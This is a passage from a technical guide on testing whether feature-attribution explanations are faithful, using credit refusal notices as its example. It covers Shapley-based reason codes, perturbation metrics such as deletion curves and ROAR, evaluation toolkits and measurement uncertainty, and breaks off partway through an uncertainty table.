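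A notice is therefore a short rationale that must be accurate, but the rules do not define what makes a reason "principal". Nair, Feng and colleagues proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the procedure.

The lender picks a reference applicant whom the model would approve. It measures the gap between the two applicants' log-odds of default, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of no default. It then uses Shapley values to divide this gap among the features, replacing the values of absent features with the reference applicant's. The lender gives the features with the largest shares as its reasons.

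Nair and colleagues tried this on simulated credit card data, where applicants were refused if their risk exceeded 25%. They compared one refused applicant, whose risk was 29.4%, with a reference profile built from the 75th percentile of each feature, whose risk was 1.6%. After they merged closely related features, the age of the applicant's credit history accounted for 59% of the gap in risk and recent credit inquiries for 36%.

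This applicant was 3.24 log-odds units from the reference but missed the 25% cutoff by only 0.22, about 7% of that distance. The two reasons explain why the applicant looked riskier than a very safe profile, but they may not best explain why the applicant narrowly missed approval.

### Choosing the reference applicant

Nair and colleagues let the lender choose the reference, which could be a profile with very favourable values, a median profile, or the nearest point at which the model would approve the loan. The nearest point shows applicants the smallest change they need for approval, but it differs for each applicant and depends on a cutoff that the lender has estimated from data.

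Shanklin and colleagues argue for an approved reference close to the cutoff, because a notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and should help applicants see where they fell short. They support this with the CFPB's first example of an acceptable method, which compares an applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. But the CFPB's second example compares the applicant with all applicants, so the rules do not require a reference near the cutoff.

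Even when an explanation compares an applicant only with people near the cutoff, the choice of those people can change the explanation. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records and compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had only just passed, chosen either at random or for being the most similar to the applicant. Switching between these two methods changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula behind the simulation changed it for only about 7%.

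One applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of the available credit. The random group also used 53% on average, but only about half had a late payment. Compared with this group, the applicant's late payments contributed 1.87 units of log-odds and credit use contributed slightly less than zero. Everyone in the similar group had a late payment, but their average credit use was 27%. Compared with this group, the applicant's credit use contributed 1.14 and late payments 0.61. Both explanations are correct for their comparison group, though Sudjianto and Burakov chose this applicant as an extreme case.

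Sudjianto and Burakov also separate claims about a model's score from claims about default. Suppose people with an otherwise identical record default 10% of the time, and learning about one applicant's credit use raises the estimate to 20%. Credit use then adds information about the risk of default. They distinguish this information from credit use's share of the score gap and do not regard it as a reason for an adverse action notice.

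### Dividing a joint effect

Shanklin and colleagues also rewrote the Wells Fargo procedure as a faithfulness specification. Each comparison replaces a group of the applicant's factors with the reference values, and the groups are chosen with probabilities derived from the Shapley formula. Each assessment pairs the resulting fall in the score with the share of the factors named in the notice that were replaced. The aggregation rule is the correlation between these two quantities. Among notices that name the same number of factors, this correlation gives the same ranking as the average Shapley value of the named factors.

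The procedure is therefore justified if the principal reasons are the factors with the largest shares of the gap. Shanklin and colleagues give an example where this definition gives an awkward result. A short credit history and high credit use add 4 to the log-odds only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

In the Shapley calculation, whichever of credit history and credit use is added first contributes 0 and the other contributes 4, so each averages 2. A notice with two reasons therefore lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting credit use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the credit-use figure in the applicant's file were wrong, the notice would give them no reason to check it.

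Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this problem, but it can miss factors that matter. Suppose a model adds a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are bad. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor appears to have any effect.

Even in the original example, that ranking does not identify the best pair of factors to correct. It puts credit history and credit use first, but correcting both removes only 4. Correcting late payments and inquiries removes 5.5, and correcting credit use and late payments removes 7. Neither ranking selects that last pair, which is the best choice for an applicant who can fix two things. A notice with four reasons would avoid the problem here, but not in a model with dozens of factors.

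### What attributions cannot establish

Loan applicants who read that their debts contributed most to a refusal will probably conclude that lower debts would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that for many popular attribution methods, this inference can be no better than random guessing.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate parts, the attributions for the model are the sum of the attributions for the parts. The theorem also assumes a moderately rich class of models, such as neural networks, in which behaviour near one input does not determine behaviour further away. Finally, it assumes that the reference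 inputs extend beyond the small region the user is asking about.

A model with one feature shows why the inference fails. Suppose the model uses only the debt ratio and gives an applicant with a ratio of 40% a risk of 70%, against a reference risk of 20%. Completeness requires an attribution of 50 points. In one model, cutting the ratio to 35% lowers the risk to 50%. In another, the risk curve has a bump, and the same cut raises the risk to 80%. Both models give the same attribution, so nobody can tell from it whether the cut would help. The proof uses linearity to extend this result to models with many features.

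The guarantee fails in the worst case. Suppose a rule that uses only the attributions has at least an 80% chance of detecting some behaviour in any model that has it. Then, for some model without that behaviour, the rule has at least an 80% chance of raising a false alarm. Its worst-case performance is therefore no better than that of a weighted coin that comes up "yes" 80% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues apply this result to predicting how a model responds near an input, identifying spurious features and advising people how to change a decision.

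Despite the theorem, the attributions can still be correct about how the gap from the reference divides among the features. The inference also works for some models. In a linear model, the attribution shows the direction of a feature's effect if the user knows how the applicant's value differs from the reference. The theorem does not cover plain gradients, because they are not complete, and they describe how the model responds to very small changes.

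The simplest alternative is to query the model. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once someone has defined the task, repeated evaluations of the model can outperform complex attribution methods. To find out whether modest cuts in debt could raise the predicted risk, a bank could run the model on 100 random cuts. If 5% of the possible cuts raised the risk, the chance of missing them in all 100 trials would be 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%.

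A later theorem shows why the claim also has to identify the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning they carry nearly the same information. A complete ranking orders every pair of features. Two equally accurate models may rank a collinear pair in opposite orders, so a ranking that is faithful to both must change between them. A stable ranking must leave the pair unranked or be wrong about one of the models. Merging related features, as Nair and colleagues did, avoids ranking them against each other.

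### Questions to answer before computing a score

An evaluator should answer these questions in writing before anyone sees a result:

1. Which model and which output does the explanation concern? The answer should give the model's version and say whether the output is a decision, a probability or a log-odds score.
2. What would make the explanation false? The evaluator should write the claim as a full sentence, such as "with typical debts, this applicant would have been approved", and check whether readers understand the explanation that way.
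3. Which altered inputs will the test use, and what reference values will replace the original ones?
4. Which features have to change together? Credit use is the balance divided by the limit, for example, so a test that changes only one of the three creates an impossible applicant.
5. Which response counts in the explanation's favour: a fall in the score, a change in either direction, a different decision, or a match with a stated number?
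6. How will the test combine its comparisons, and how will it treat effects that several features produce together?
7. What justifies each of these choices? If neither the rules nor the explanation's form and purpose favour one option, the evaluator should plan to report the score under several.
8. What result counts as a pass? A bank that approves anyone with a risk below 45% might require that correcting the factors named in a letter brings the applicant's risk below 45%, and decide in advance how many letters may fail.

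## Scoring faithfulness by changing the input

After writing down what an explanation claims, testers most often check the claim by changing the input, running the model again and comparing the two outputs. Researchers call this a perturbation test. It works on any model the tester can query.

A small invented model shows how the scores work. It predicts an applicant's risk of default from three features:

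s = 0.1 + 0.6·max(x1, x2) + 0.2·x3

Here x1 is 1 if one credit bureau's records show a late payment, x2 is 1 if a second bureau's records show one, and x3 is 1 if the loan is long. Each is otherwise 0. The term max(x1, x2) is the larger of x1 and x2, so the risk rises by 0.6 whether one bureau or both report a late payment. The applicant has all three features, (1, 1, 1), and a risk of 0.9. The reference input is an applicant with none of them, (0, 0, 0), and a risk of 0.1.

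### The procedure

1. Choose the output score. For a classifier this is usually the probability of the class it first predicted, and the tester keeps following that class even if the altered input changes the prediction. The scale matters when the tester averages over cases. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.90 is slightly smaller than a fall from 0.55 to 0.45, but in log-odds it is about six times as large.
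2. Choose which features to alter, and whether to alter them singly or in groups. With images, testers usually alter whole patches, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information.
3. Choose the reference input. Sarpong and Commey list the common options: zeros, the average of the data, a random training example, or something suited to the material, such as a blurred copy of an image or a paraphrase of a sentence.
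4. Run the model on the original input and on each altered one.
5. Compare the change in the score with what the explanation claims, using one of the formulas below.
6. Aggregate the results, first over the altered inputs for one case and then over many cases. A simple average over cases gives most weight to the commonest class, so some testers average within each class first.

### Scoring a rationale

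For a rationale R, let x_R be the input that keeps the features in R and takes the rest from the reference input. Let x∖R be the input that takes the features in R from the reference input and keeps the rest.

Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x∖R)

Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x_R)

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when the tester removes the rationale, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only the rationale remains, and lower is better. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a value of 0 means the rationale was fully sufficient.

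| Rationale | Risk with only the rationale kept | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Risk with the rationale removed | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x1} | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| {x3} | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| {x1, x2} | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| {x1, x3} | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Of the two single-feature rationales, {x1} does better on sufficiency and {x3} on comprehensiveness. One bureau's report is enough to keep the risk at 0.7, but removing it changes nothing while the other bureau's report remains. The long loan adds little by itself, but no other feature can replace it. Of the two-feature rationales, {x1, x3} does better on sufficiency and {x1, x2} on comprehensiveness.

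Longer rationales tend to do better on both scores. A rationale with all three features would have a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.8, the best possible values here, but the applicant would not learn which feature mattered most. Testers therefore compare rationales of equal length or average over several lengths. For text, Shanklin and colleagues describe a version that uses the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model processes.

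The reference input can also change the result. Suppose the tester switches the reference from the applicant with no late payments to a real applicant whose second bureau reports a late payment, (0, 1, 0). The rationale {x1} still has a sufficiency of 0.2. But keeping only x3 now produces the input (0, 1, 1), which has a risk of 0.9, so the sufficiency of {x3} improves from 0.6 to 0. {x3} now beats {x1} on both scores, although the model and the applicant being explained are the same.

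### Deletion and insertion curves

An attribution ranks all the features, so a tester can also remove them one after another. Let S_k be the k highest-ranked features.

Deletion area = average height of the curve s(x∖S_k) as k goes from 0 to the number of features

Insertion area = average height of the curve s(x_S_k) over the same range

A good ranking makes the score fall early during deletion, so a smaller area under the deletion curve is better. During insertion, the tester starts from the reference input and restores features in order. A good ranking makes the score recover early, so a larger area under the insertion curve is better.

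For the order x1, x2, x3, the deletion curve passes through 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. Straight lines between these points have average heights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, which gives an area of 0.567. Swapping x1 and x2 never changes the result in this model, so three orders cover all the possibilities.

| Order | Deletion curve | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion curve | Insertion area (higher is better) |
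|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.567 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.633 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.700 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.700 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.633 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.567 |

The order x1, x3, x2 has the best insertion area and the worst deletion area. Restoring one bureau's report and the long loan brings the risk back to 0.9 in two steps. During deletion, however, the second bureau's report stays in place until the last step and keeps the risk high.

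Some papers report the area over the deletion curve, which is the average fall in the score, so a higher value is better. The original deletion and insertion tests also use different reference inputs. According to Shanklin and colleagues, deletion sets pixels to zero, while insertion restores them onto a blurred copy of the image.

A heatmap's score also depends on which class it explains. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested seven kinds of heatmap on a model that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. Some show the evidence for one chosen class, while others show what influenced the model in general. Grad-CAM, which uses gradients and explains one class, had a deletion area of 0.336, against 0.512 for a random order. Averaging its heatmaps over the three classes raised the area to 0.475. Much of its advantage seems to have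 come from targeting a particular class, so comparing it directly with a general heatmap would be unfair.

### Scoring the numbers in an attribution

Curves use only the order of the features. Infidelity tests the numbers themselves, by treating them as predictions of how far the score will fall:

Infidelity = average over I of ( φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )²

Here φ is the list of attributions, and I is the amount the tester subtracts from each feature. The product φ·I multiplies each attribution by the amount subtracted from its feature and adds up the results. A lower score is better, and 0 means every prediction was exact.

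The applicant's Shapley values are (0.3, 0.3, 0.2), because the two bureaus share the 0.6 equally. If the tester removes one feature at a time, the predicted falls are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, but the actual falls are 0, 0 and 0.2. The squared errors are therefore 0.09, 0.09 and 0, and the infidelity is their mean, 0.06. If the tester removes all three features together, the predicted and actual falls are both 0.8, so the infidelity is 0.

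Changing only the perturbation reverses the ranking. The attribution (0, 0, 0.2) is exactly right for single removals, so its infidelity is 0. For the joint removal, it predicts a fall of 0.2 instead of 0.8, so its infidelity is 0.36.

The perfect score for Shapley values under joint removal is weak evidence in their favour, because any three numbers that add up to 0.8 would get the same score. This includes (0, 0, 0.8), which attributes the entire 0.8 to the long loan.

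Faithfulness correlation asks for less than infidelity. The tester draws many random sets of features, all of the same size, and removes each set in turn:

Faithfulness correlation = correlation, over the sets S, between s(x) − s(x∖S) and the sum of the attributions in S

The result runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so an attribution can score a perfect 1 even if all its numbers are a hundred times too large, an error that infidelity would penalize heavily.

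| Test | Shapley values (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) | Attribution (0, 0, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, one feature removed | 0.06 | 0 |
| Infidelity, two features removed | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Infidelity, all three removed | 0 | 0.36 |
| Faithfulness correlation, one feature removed | −1 | 1 |
| Faithfulness correlation, two features removed | 1 | −1 |

Changing the set size from one feature to two turns the best possible correlation into the worst possible one. The effect is extreme with only three features, but a tester working with images also has to choose a set size. For example, *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) reports drawing 100 random sets of 7,526 values, each about 5% of the 150,528 colour values in an image, and replacing them with the average colour of the training images.

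### Inputs unlike the training data

The main technical objection to perturbation tests is that the altered inputs may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Suppose both bureaus always receive the same reports, so x1 and x2 agree for every applicant in the training data. Removing x1 alone creates the input (0, 1, 1), which appears nowhere in that data.

If the model used min(x1, x2), the smaller of the two, instead of max(x1, x2), it would give every applicant in the data the same risk as before, but the comprehensiveness of {x1} would rise from 0 to 0.6. Both models fit the training data equally well, so the score depends on how a model behaves on inputs outside that data.

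Both scores correctly describe their models, which is enough to test some claims. If the letter states that correcting one bureau's record would lower the risk, then (0, 1, 1) is the right input to test, because an applicant could create it by getting an error fixed. The objection is stronger for a photograph partly covered by grey squares. The score could fall because the squares covered the evidence or because the model handles grey squares badly.

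Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information, so the original network probably failed mostly because the altered images were unlike those it was trained on.

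This can make a bad explanation look good. Hooker and colleagues also built a dataset with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the answer, and removed the features in the worst order, with the useless ones first. The original model's accuracy fell quickly, as it would for a good ranking. When they retrained the model after each removal, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and only the four informative ones were left.

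### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues turned this into a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). The tester uses an explanation method to rank the pixels in every training and test image, then replaces the top-ranked share with the average colour. The tester then trains a model from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy indicates a better explanation method.

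The new model is trained on images with gaps, so gaps no longer make an image unlike its training data. But training new models takes a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods at five levels of removal on three datasets and trained five networks for each combination, for a total of 1,350 training runs.

ROAR also scores a different model from the one that produced the explanations. If a tester removes x1 and retrains, the new model can get the same information from x2, so its accuracy stays the same even if the original model used only x1. Hooker and colleagues suggest testing several levels of removal, because accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy of the information is removed. ROAR compares methods over a whole dataset, so a bank cannot use it to check whether one applicant's letter is accurate.

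The shape of the deleted region can also distort the score. If a heatmap covers the bird in each photograph exactly, deleting the highlighted pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole. A retrained model might recognise the species from the outline, and an excellent heatmap would then get a poor score.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias in the other direction. They removed half of each image in a collection of bird photographs, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. The retrained network's accuracy was 70.99% with the scattered pixels removed and 28.15% with the rectangle removed. By ROAR's standard, the rectangle is a far better explanation, even though neither choice contains any information about a model.

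Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps, which makes the removed areas more compact. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. They conclude that a better ROAR score does not by itself show that a map contains more information about the model.

### Filling the gaps with plausible values

Retraining is unnecessary if the tester can fill the gaps with values that the original model handles normally. Rong, Leemann and colleagues argued in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that earlier tests took too much computation and produced conflicting rankings. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), they showed that the shape of the removed area leaks information about the class, and they replaced retraining with estimating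 the missing values (imputation). Their test, ROAD, takes much less computation than ROAR because the tester keeps the original model. However, ROAD is still biased towards compact shapes, since blurring improved its score in 78 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons.

A better generator can produce more realistic fillings. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared five ways of filling hidden parts of ImageNet photographs:

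- the average colour of the dataset
- pieces of a random training image
- a colour sampled from the same photograph
- a simple algorithm that extends the surrounding pixels
- a diffusion model, which generates realistic image content to match the rest of the picture

Researchers hid random parts of each photograph and measured how confidently the model still recognised the original class. Filling the hidden parts with a diffusion model preserved that confidence best. Filling them with pieces of other photographs did badly, even though each piece was natural, apparently because the pieces contradicted the rest of the picture.

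People can't reliably predict how a model will handle a filled image from how it looks to them. Blücher and colleagues tested two networks with the same architecture but different training. One network's confidence fell quickly when they covered parts of the image with flat colour. The other, trained on heavily altered images, still recognised the object with most of the image covered.

Realistic filling takes far more computing time. The generator may also paint in a different object, which gives the model evidence for another class, or restore the evidence that the tester meant to remove. If x1 and x2 always agree, for example, the most realistic value for a missing x1 is the value of x2. If a model used only x1, its output would not change when x1 was removed and filled in this way, and the tester would wrongly conclude that x1 was irrelevant.

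Testers can partly guard against such side effects with a control. The 2026 video study regenerates the input without the content that an explanation names, and compares the effect with that of deleting the same number of randomly chosen items. If the effects are the same, the named content matters no more than a random selection.

### Removing parts inside the model

With some models, a tester can leave out part of an input without putting anything in its place. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models and many image models, divides its input into pieces and combines information from them in a step called attention. In attention masking, the tester blocks chosen pieces from that step.

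Poolpol and colleagues compared this with three fixed fillings on the breast scans. The table shows the deletion areas for a random order and for the two best kinds of heatmap.

| Treatment of removed patches | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
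| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

With black patches, the best heatmaps did barely better than a random order. The black value lay far outside the normal range of the scans, so removing patches probably disrupted the model wherever they were. With attention masking, the gap between the best heatmaps and a random order was about twenty times as large. Poolpol and colleagues write that, in general, methods perform much like random masking under fixed fillings, but their figures clearly show this only for black. The ranking of the two leading methods also changes with the filling, but the differences are too small to mean much.

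Attention masking works only in transformers and requires access to the model's internals. It has some independent support. Blücher and colleagues found that leaving patches out affected a transformer's confidence in nearly the same way as filling them in with a diffusion model, although the two techniques have little in common.

Developers can also train a model to handle inputs with missing parts. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) further trained RoBERTa, a language model, on text in which a special symbol replaced some of the tokens. The researchers could then replace any token with this symbol without creating an unfamiliar input, and performance did not fall on any of their 16 datasets. Unlike ROAR, this method requires only one extra round of training. But the training has to happen before deployment, because it creates a new model, and tests on the new model do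 not show whether explanations of the old one were faithful.

*F-Fidelity* (2024) offers another framework for withstanding unfamiliar inputs, which its designers tested on images, time series and text.

A model may reach its answer in a different way even when the changed input looks familiar. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that insertion and deletion check only the output. The researchers built explanations to get high insertion scores, then examined the network's internal computation. They describe a failure in which the score stays high even though the internal features behind the original prediction no longer support that prediction. This matters mainly for explanations that make a claim about the internal computation.

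### Separating the order of removal from the filling

Blücher and colleagues also looked for a score that depended less on the filling. They combined the five fillings with four patch sizes and two networks to create 40 test settings, and ranked the same explanation methods in each. They got 17 different rankings when they removed the most important features first, and 23 when they removed the least important first. The filling had the largest effect on how well the networks handled hidden parts, about two and a half times the effect of the number of patches.

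They attribute this to how the filling affects the curve for a random order. A filling that disrupts the model makes every curve fall quickly, including this one. Even if an explanation ranks the features well, replacing the most important ones first can then lower the score only slightly faster than a random order does, as happened with the black patches in the breast scans. Replacing the least important ones first can keep the score much higher than a random order does. A gentle filling makes the random curve fall slowly, so the larger difference appears when the most important features are replaced first.

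Blücher and colleagues therefore combine the two curves in a score called symmetric relevance gain:

Symmetric relevance gain = area with the least important features removed first − area with the most important removed first

A higher score is better, and a random order scores zero on average whatever the filling. One formula in the paper swaps the good directions for the two areas, but the accompanying diagram has them right. The new score reduced the number of rankings from 17 and 23 to seven, and the remaining disagreements involved only neighbouring methods near the bottom. It also lets the tester use a filling that takes less computation than a diffusion model.

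In the three-feature model, removing the least important features first produces the insertion curve in reverse, so the combined score is the insertion area minus the deletion area. This score is 0.067 for the order (x1, x2, x3), 0 for (x1, x3, x2), and −0.067 for (x3, x1, x2).

The order x1, x3, x2 was the best on insertion and the worst on deletion, but its combined score was the same as a random order's. The combined score therefore hides a difference that matters when testing a specific claim. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) found a milder case when it scored ImageNet heatmaps in the same way, setting 196 patches to zero one by one. BiCAM had the best combined score, 0.382 against 0.369 for AGCAM. But AGCAM did slightly better when the most important patches were set to zero first, with an area of 0.161 against BiCAM's 0.165 (lower is better).

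A more consistent ranking may be no more accurate. Subtracting one curve from the other cancels their shared dependence on the filling, but the model still processes the same strange images.

Blücher and colleagues found that Shapley values, which also need a filling for absent features, still usually scored best when the test used the same filling. The effect was modest, at most about 0.07 on a scale where the best method scored 0.47, but a developer who chooses both the explanation method and the test could use it to gain an advantage.

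### What the toolkits compute

Several free software packages calculate these scores. Quantus and OpenXAI cover several types of data. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) presents a package of the same name for text classification and compares it with ferret, which is also for text, and Captum, a general library of attribution methods.

| Toolkit | Metrics | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
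| Quantus | 27 | Faithfulness, robustness, localization, complexity, randomization and mathematical axioms |
| OpenXAI | 11 | Faithfulness and stability |
| EvalxNLP | 9 | Faithfulness (4), plausibility (3) and complexity (2) |
| ferret | 6 | Explanations of text models |
| Captum | 2 | Infidelity and sensitivity |

One of OpenXAI's faithfulness scores, the prediction gap on important features, adds random noise to the top-ranked features and averages the absolute change in the model's output, so a higher score is better. A matching score adds noise to the unimportant features, and for that one a lower score is better.

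In the three-feature model, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to x1 changes the risk by 0.024 on average, because x1 affects the maximum whenever the noise pushes it above x2. Adding the same noise to x3 changes the risk by only 0.016. So {x1} does better than {x3} on this test, although it does worse on comprehensiveness, where the tester sets features to zero.

EvalxNLP's standard versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency use soft masking, which randomly erases some of the numbers that represent each token inside the model, instead of removing whole tokens. Dhaini and colleagues argue that complete removal gives inaccurate results, and criticise ferret for relying on metrics that use it. To compute sufficiency, for example, EvalxNLP keeps more of the important tokens and less of the others. This changes the input less than deleting words does, but most models were not trained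 on partly erased words. EvalxNLP's other two faithfulness scores are areas under curves that track performance as the software drops or masks the most important tokens, and lower is better for both.

Default settings can affect how explanation methods rank. Blücher and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients only with its default reference input of zeros. It scored 0.23 on their combined measure, below a simpler gradient method at 0.25. A different reference input might have changed that order.

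*From Flexibility to Manipulation* demonstrates the deliberate tuning of settings that Seth and Sankarapu warn about. Seemingly innocent changes to the settings greatly changed the results across several datasets, models and explanation methods. The paper suggests ranking explanation methods across many settings instead of one, which makes it harder to pick a favourable setting but helps only if all the settings test the same claim. Averaging over single and joint removals of x1, x2 and x3, for example, would mix a claim about correcting one record with a claim about the whole gap between two applicants.

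## Putting an uncertainty on the score

Suppose a bank tests two explanation methods, A and B, on the same 200 loan applications. A's rationales have an average comprehensiveness of 0.43 and B's 0.40. Before choosing A, the bank needs to know how much the 0.03 gap might change if someone repeated the test. Adel, Bilson and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology*, stress that a measurement is incomplete without a statement of its uncertainty.

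### What makes a score vary

| Source of variation | How to estimate its size |
|---|---|
| The inputs in the sample | Divide the standard deviation of the results for single inputs by the square root of the number of inputs |
| Randomness in the explanation method, such as which altered copies LIME draws | Keep the model and inputs fixed and rerun the method with new random seeds |
| Randomness in the metric, such as which sets of features it removes | Keep the explanations fixed and rerun the metric with new seeds |
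| Retraining of the model | Train several models that differ only in their seeds and repeat the whole test on each |
| The reference input | Repeat the test with every reference input that the tester could defend |
| Software defaults | Record the version and all settings, then repeat the test with other reasonable settings |

A tester can estimate several sources of variation at once. For example, a laboratory could train five models and run the explanation method five times on each. Analysis of variance, which ISO (2005) describes for such nested experiments, then separates the variation between models from the variation between runs.

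A handful of reruns of the explanation method may be enough. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) compared different numbers of runs for LIME, SHAP and a counterfactual method. It reports that five runs gave a slight overestimate of the distance between features on one dataset. On two others, SHAP's results barely changed from run to run.

An explanation can change while its score stays the same. In the three-feature model, the orders x1, x2, x3 and x2, x1, x3 put different features first but have the same deletion area, 0.567. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report at least one faithfulness metric and one stability metric. The stability metric measures how much the explanation changes, so the faithfulness score still needs its own uncertainty.

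### How much retraining changes an explanation

*The Attribution Impossibility* compares how much feature rankings change with the choice of background cases and with the random starting point of training. The researchers ranked the features of a breast cancer dataset by their SHAP values and called a pair of features unstable if its order flipped in more than 10% of comparisons. They explained one network 20 times, each time with a different random sample of 50 background cases to stand in for absent features, and 11% of the 435 pairs were unstable. With samples of 200 cases, the figure fell to 4%. Across 20 networks trained from different random starting points, 87% of the pairs were unstable.

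Part of the 87% may be due to differences in the data, because the researchers generally changed the split between training and test cases along with the seed. With tree-based models, 37% of pairs were unstable when the split changed, and 23% were unstable when only the seed changed.

They also simulated 10,000 loan applications with five related kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason depended on the model. But they found no unstable pairs in real data from the lender Lending Club, where the related features differed clearly in importance. Retraining therefore seems to matter most when features carry similar information and are about equally important.

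Each of the 25 models may still have had an accurate explanation. A bank explaining a refusal needs the reason used by the model that refused the loan, so the other 24 models add no uncertainty to that explanation. They matter if the bank claims that one explanation method works better for this kind of model in general. Averaging the attributions over all 25 gave every applicant a stable top reason, but that reason describes the average and may be wrong for the model that refused the loan.

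Broader descriptions of a model often change less than specific ones when the model is retrained. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compared attributions for route-planning models trained from four different seeds. The most important location was the same in only about half of the comparisons. The most important family of features was the same in 81% to 99% for most of the models, though only about 63% for some. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) found that correlations computed from heatmaps were stable across seeds, although the heatmaps can vary.

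To interpret such percentages, a tester needs to know how much agreement to expect by chance. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) measures the share of top-ranked features that two retrained models have in common, then repeats the calculation after shuffling the attributions.

### When a steady average hides unsteady scores

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested written descriptions of patterns of activity that a tool called a sparse autoencoder finds inside language models. One language model describes what kind of text activates a pattern, and another uses the description to predict which new text will activate it. More accurate predictions give the description a higher score.

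The researchers scored about 250 patterns with four metrics, then repeated the scoring with new random draws of example text. If the scores reflected lasting differences between patterns, the same patterns should have scored well each time. On two metrics, lasting differences explained essentially none of the variation in scores. On three of the four, the ten best patterns from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance.

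The noise in individual scores barely showed in the averages. For one of the two language models, the average on the most stable metric ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four collections of text. An average can therefore be good enough to describe a whole set of explanations even when individual scores are too noisy to choose among those explanations.

Some of the variation between text collections may reflect real differences in the text. A pattern that responds to computer code could have an excellent description and still score badly on Wikipedia. But van der Ben and colleagues also found poor agreement between two collections of general web text, where such differences are a less likely cause. They recommend repeating the scoring with several draws before comparing autoencoder designs, which accounted for at most 11% of the variance. They tested only one scoring model and one layer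 of each language model, so the proportions may differ for other scoring models or layers.

### The uncertainty budget

The standard method for combining such sources of uncertainty comes from JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), which counts some computations as measurements. The tester lists every source that contributes meaningfully and expresses each as a standard deviation, called a standard uncertainty. The tester estimates some of these values from repeated measurements (a Type A evaluation) and the rest from other information, such as a manufacturer's specification (Type B). The list of sources and their sizes is called the uncertainty budget.

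If the sources are independent, the tester combines them in quadrature, which means adding their squares and taking the square root:

Combined standard uncertainty = √(u₁² + u₂² + …)

The tester then multiplies the result by a coverage factor, often 2, to get an interval that should contain the true value about 95% of the time. If the sources of uncertainty are correlated, the formula needs extra terms.

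The bank first subtracts B's score from A's on each application. Pairing the scores removes variation that affects both methods equally, such as some applications getting higher scores than others under both. The 200 differences have a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.20, so the standard uncertainty from sampling is 0.20/√200, or 0.014. The 95% interval, about 0.002 to 0.058, excludes zero, so A appears to be better.

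That test replaced removed features with the values of an average applicant. The bank could also justify replacing them with zeros or with the values of an applicant just above the approval cutoff. With these replacements, the differences are −0.02 and 0.05. The standard deviation of the three results is 0.036.

| Source | Calculation | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
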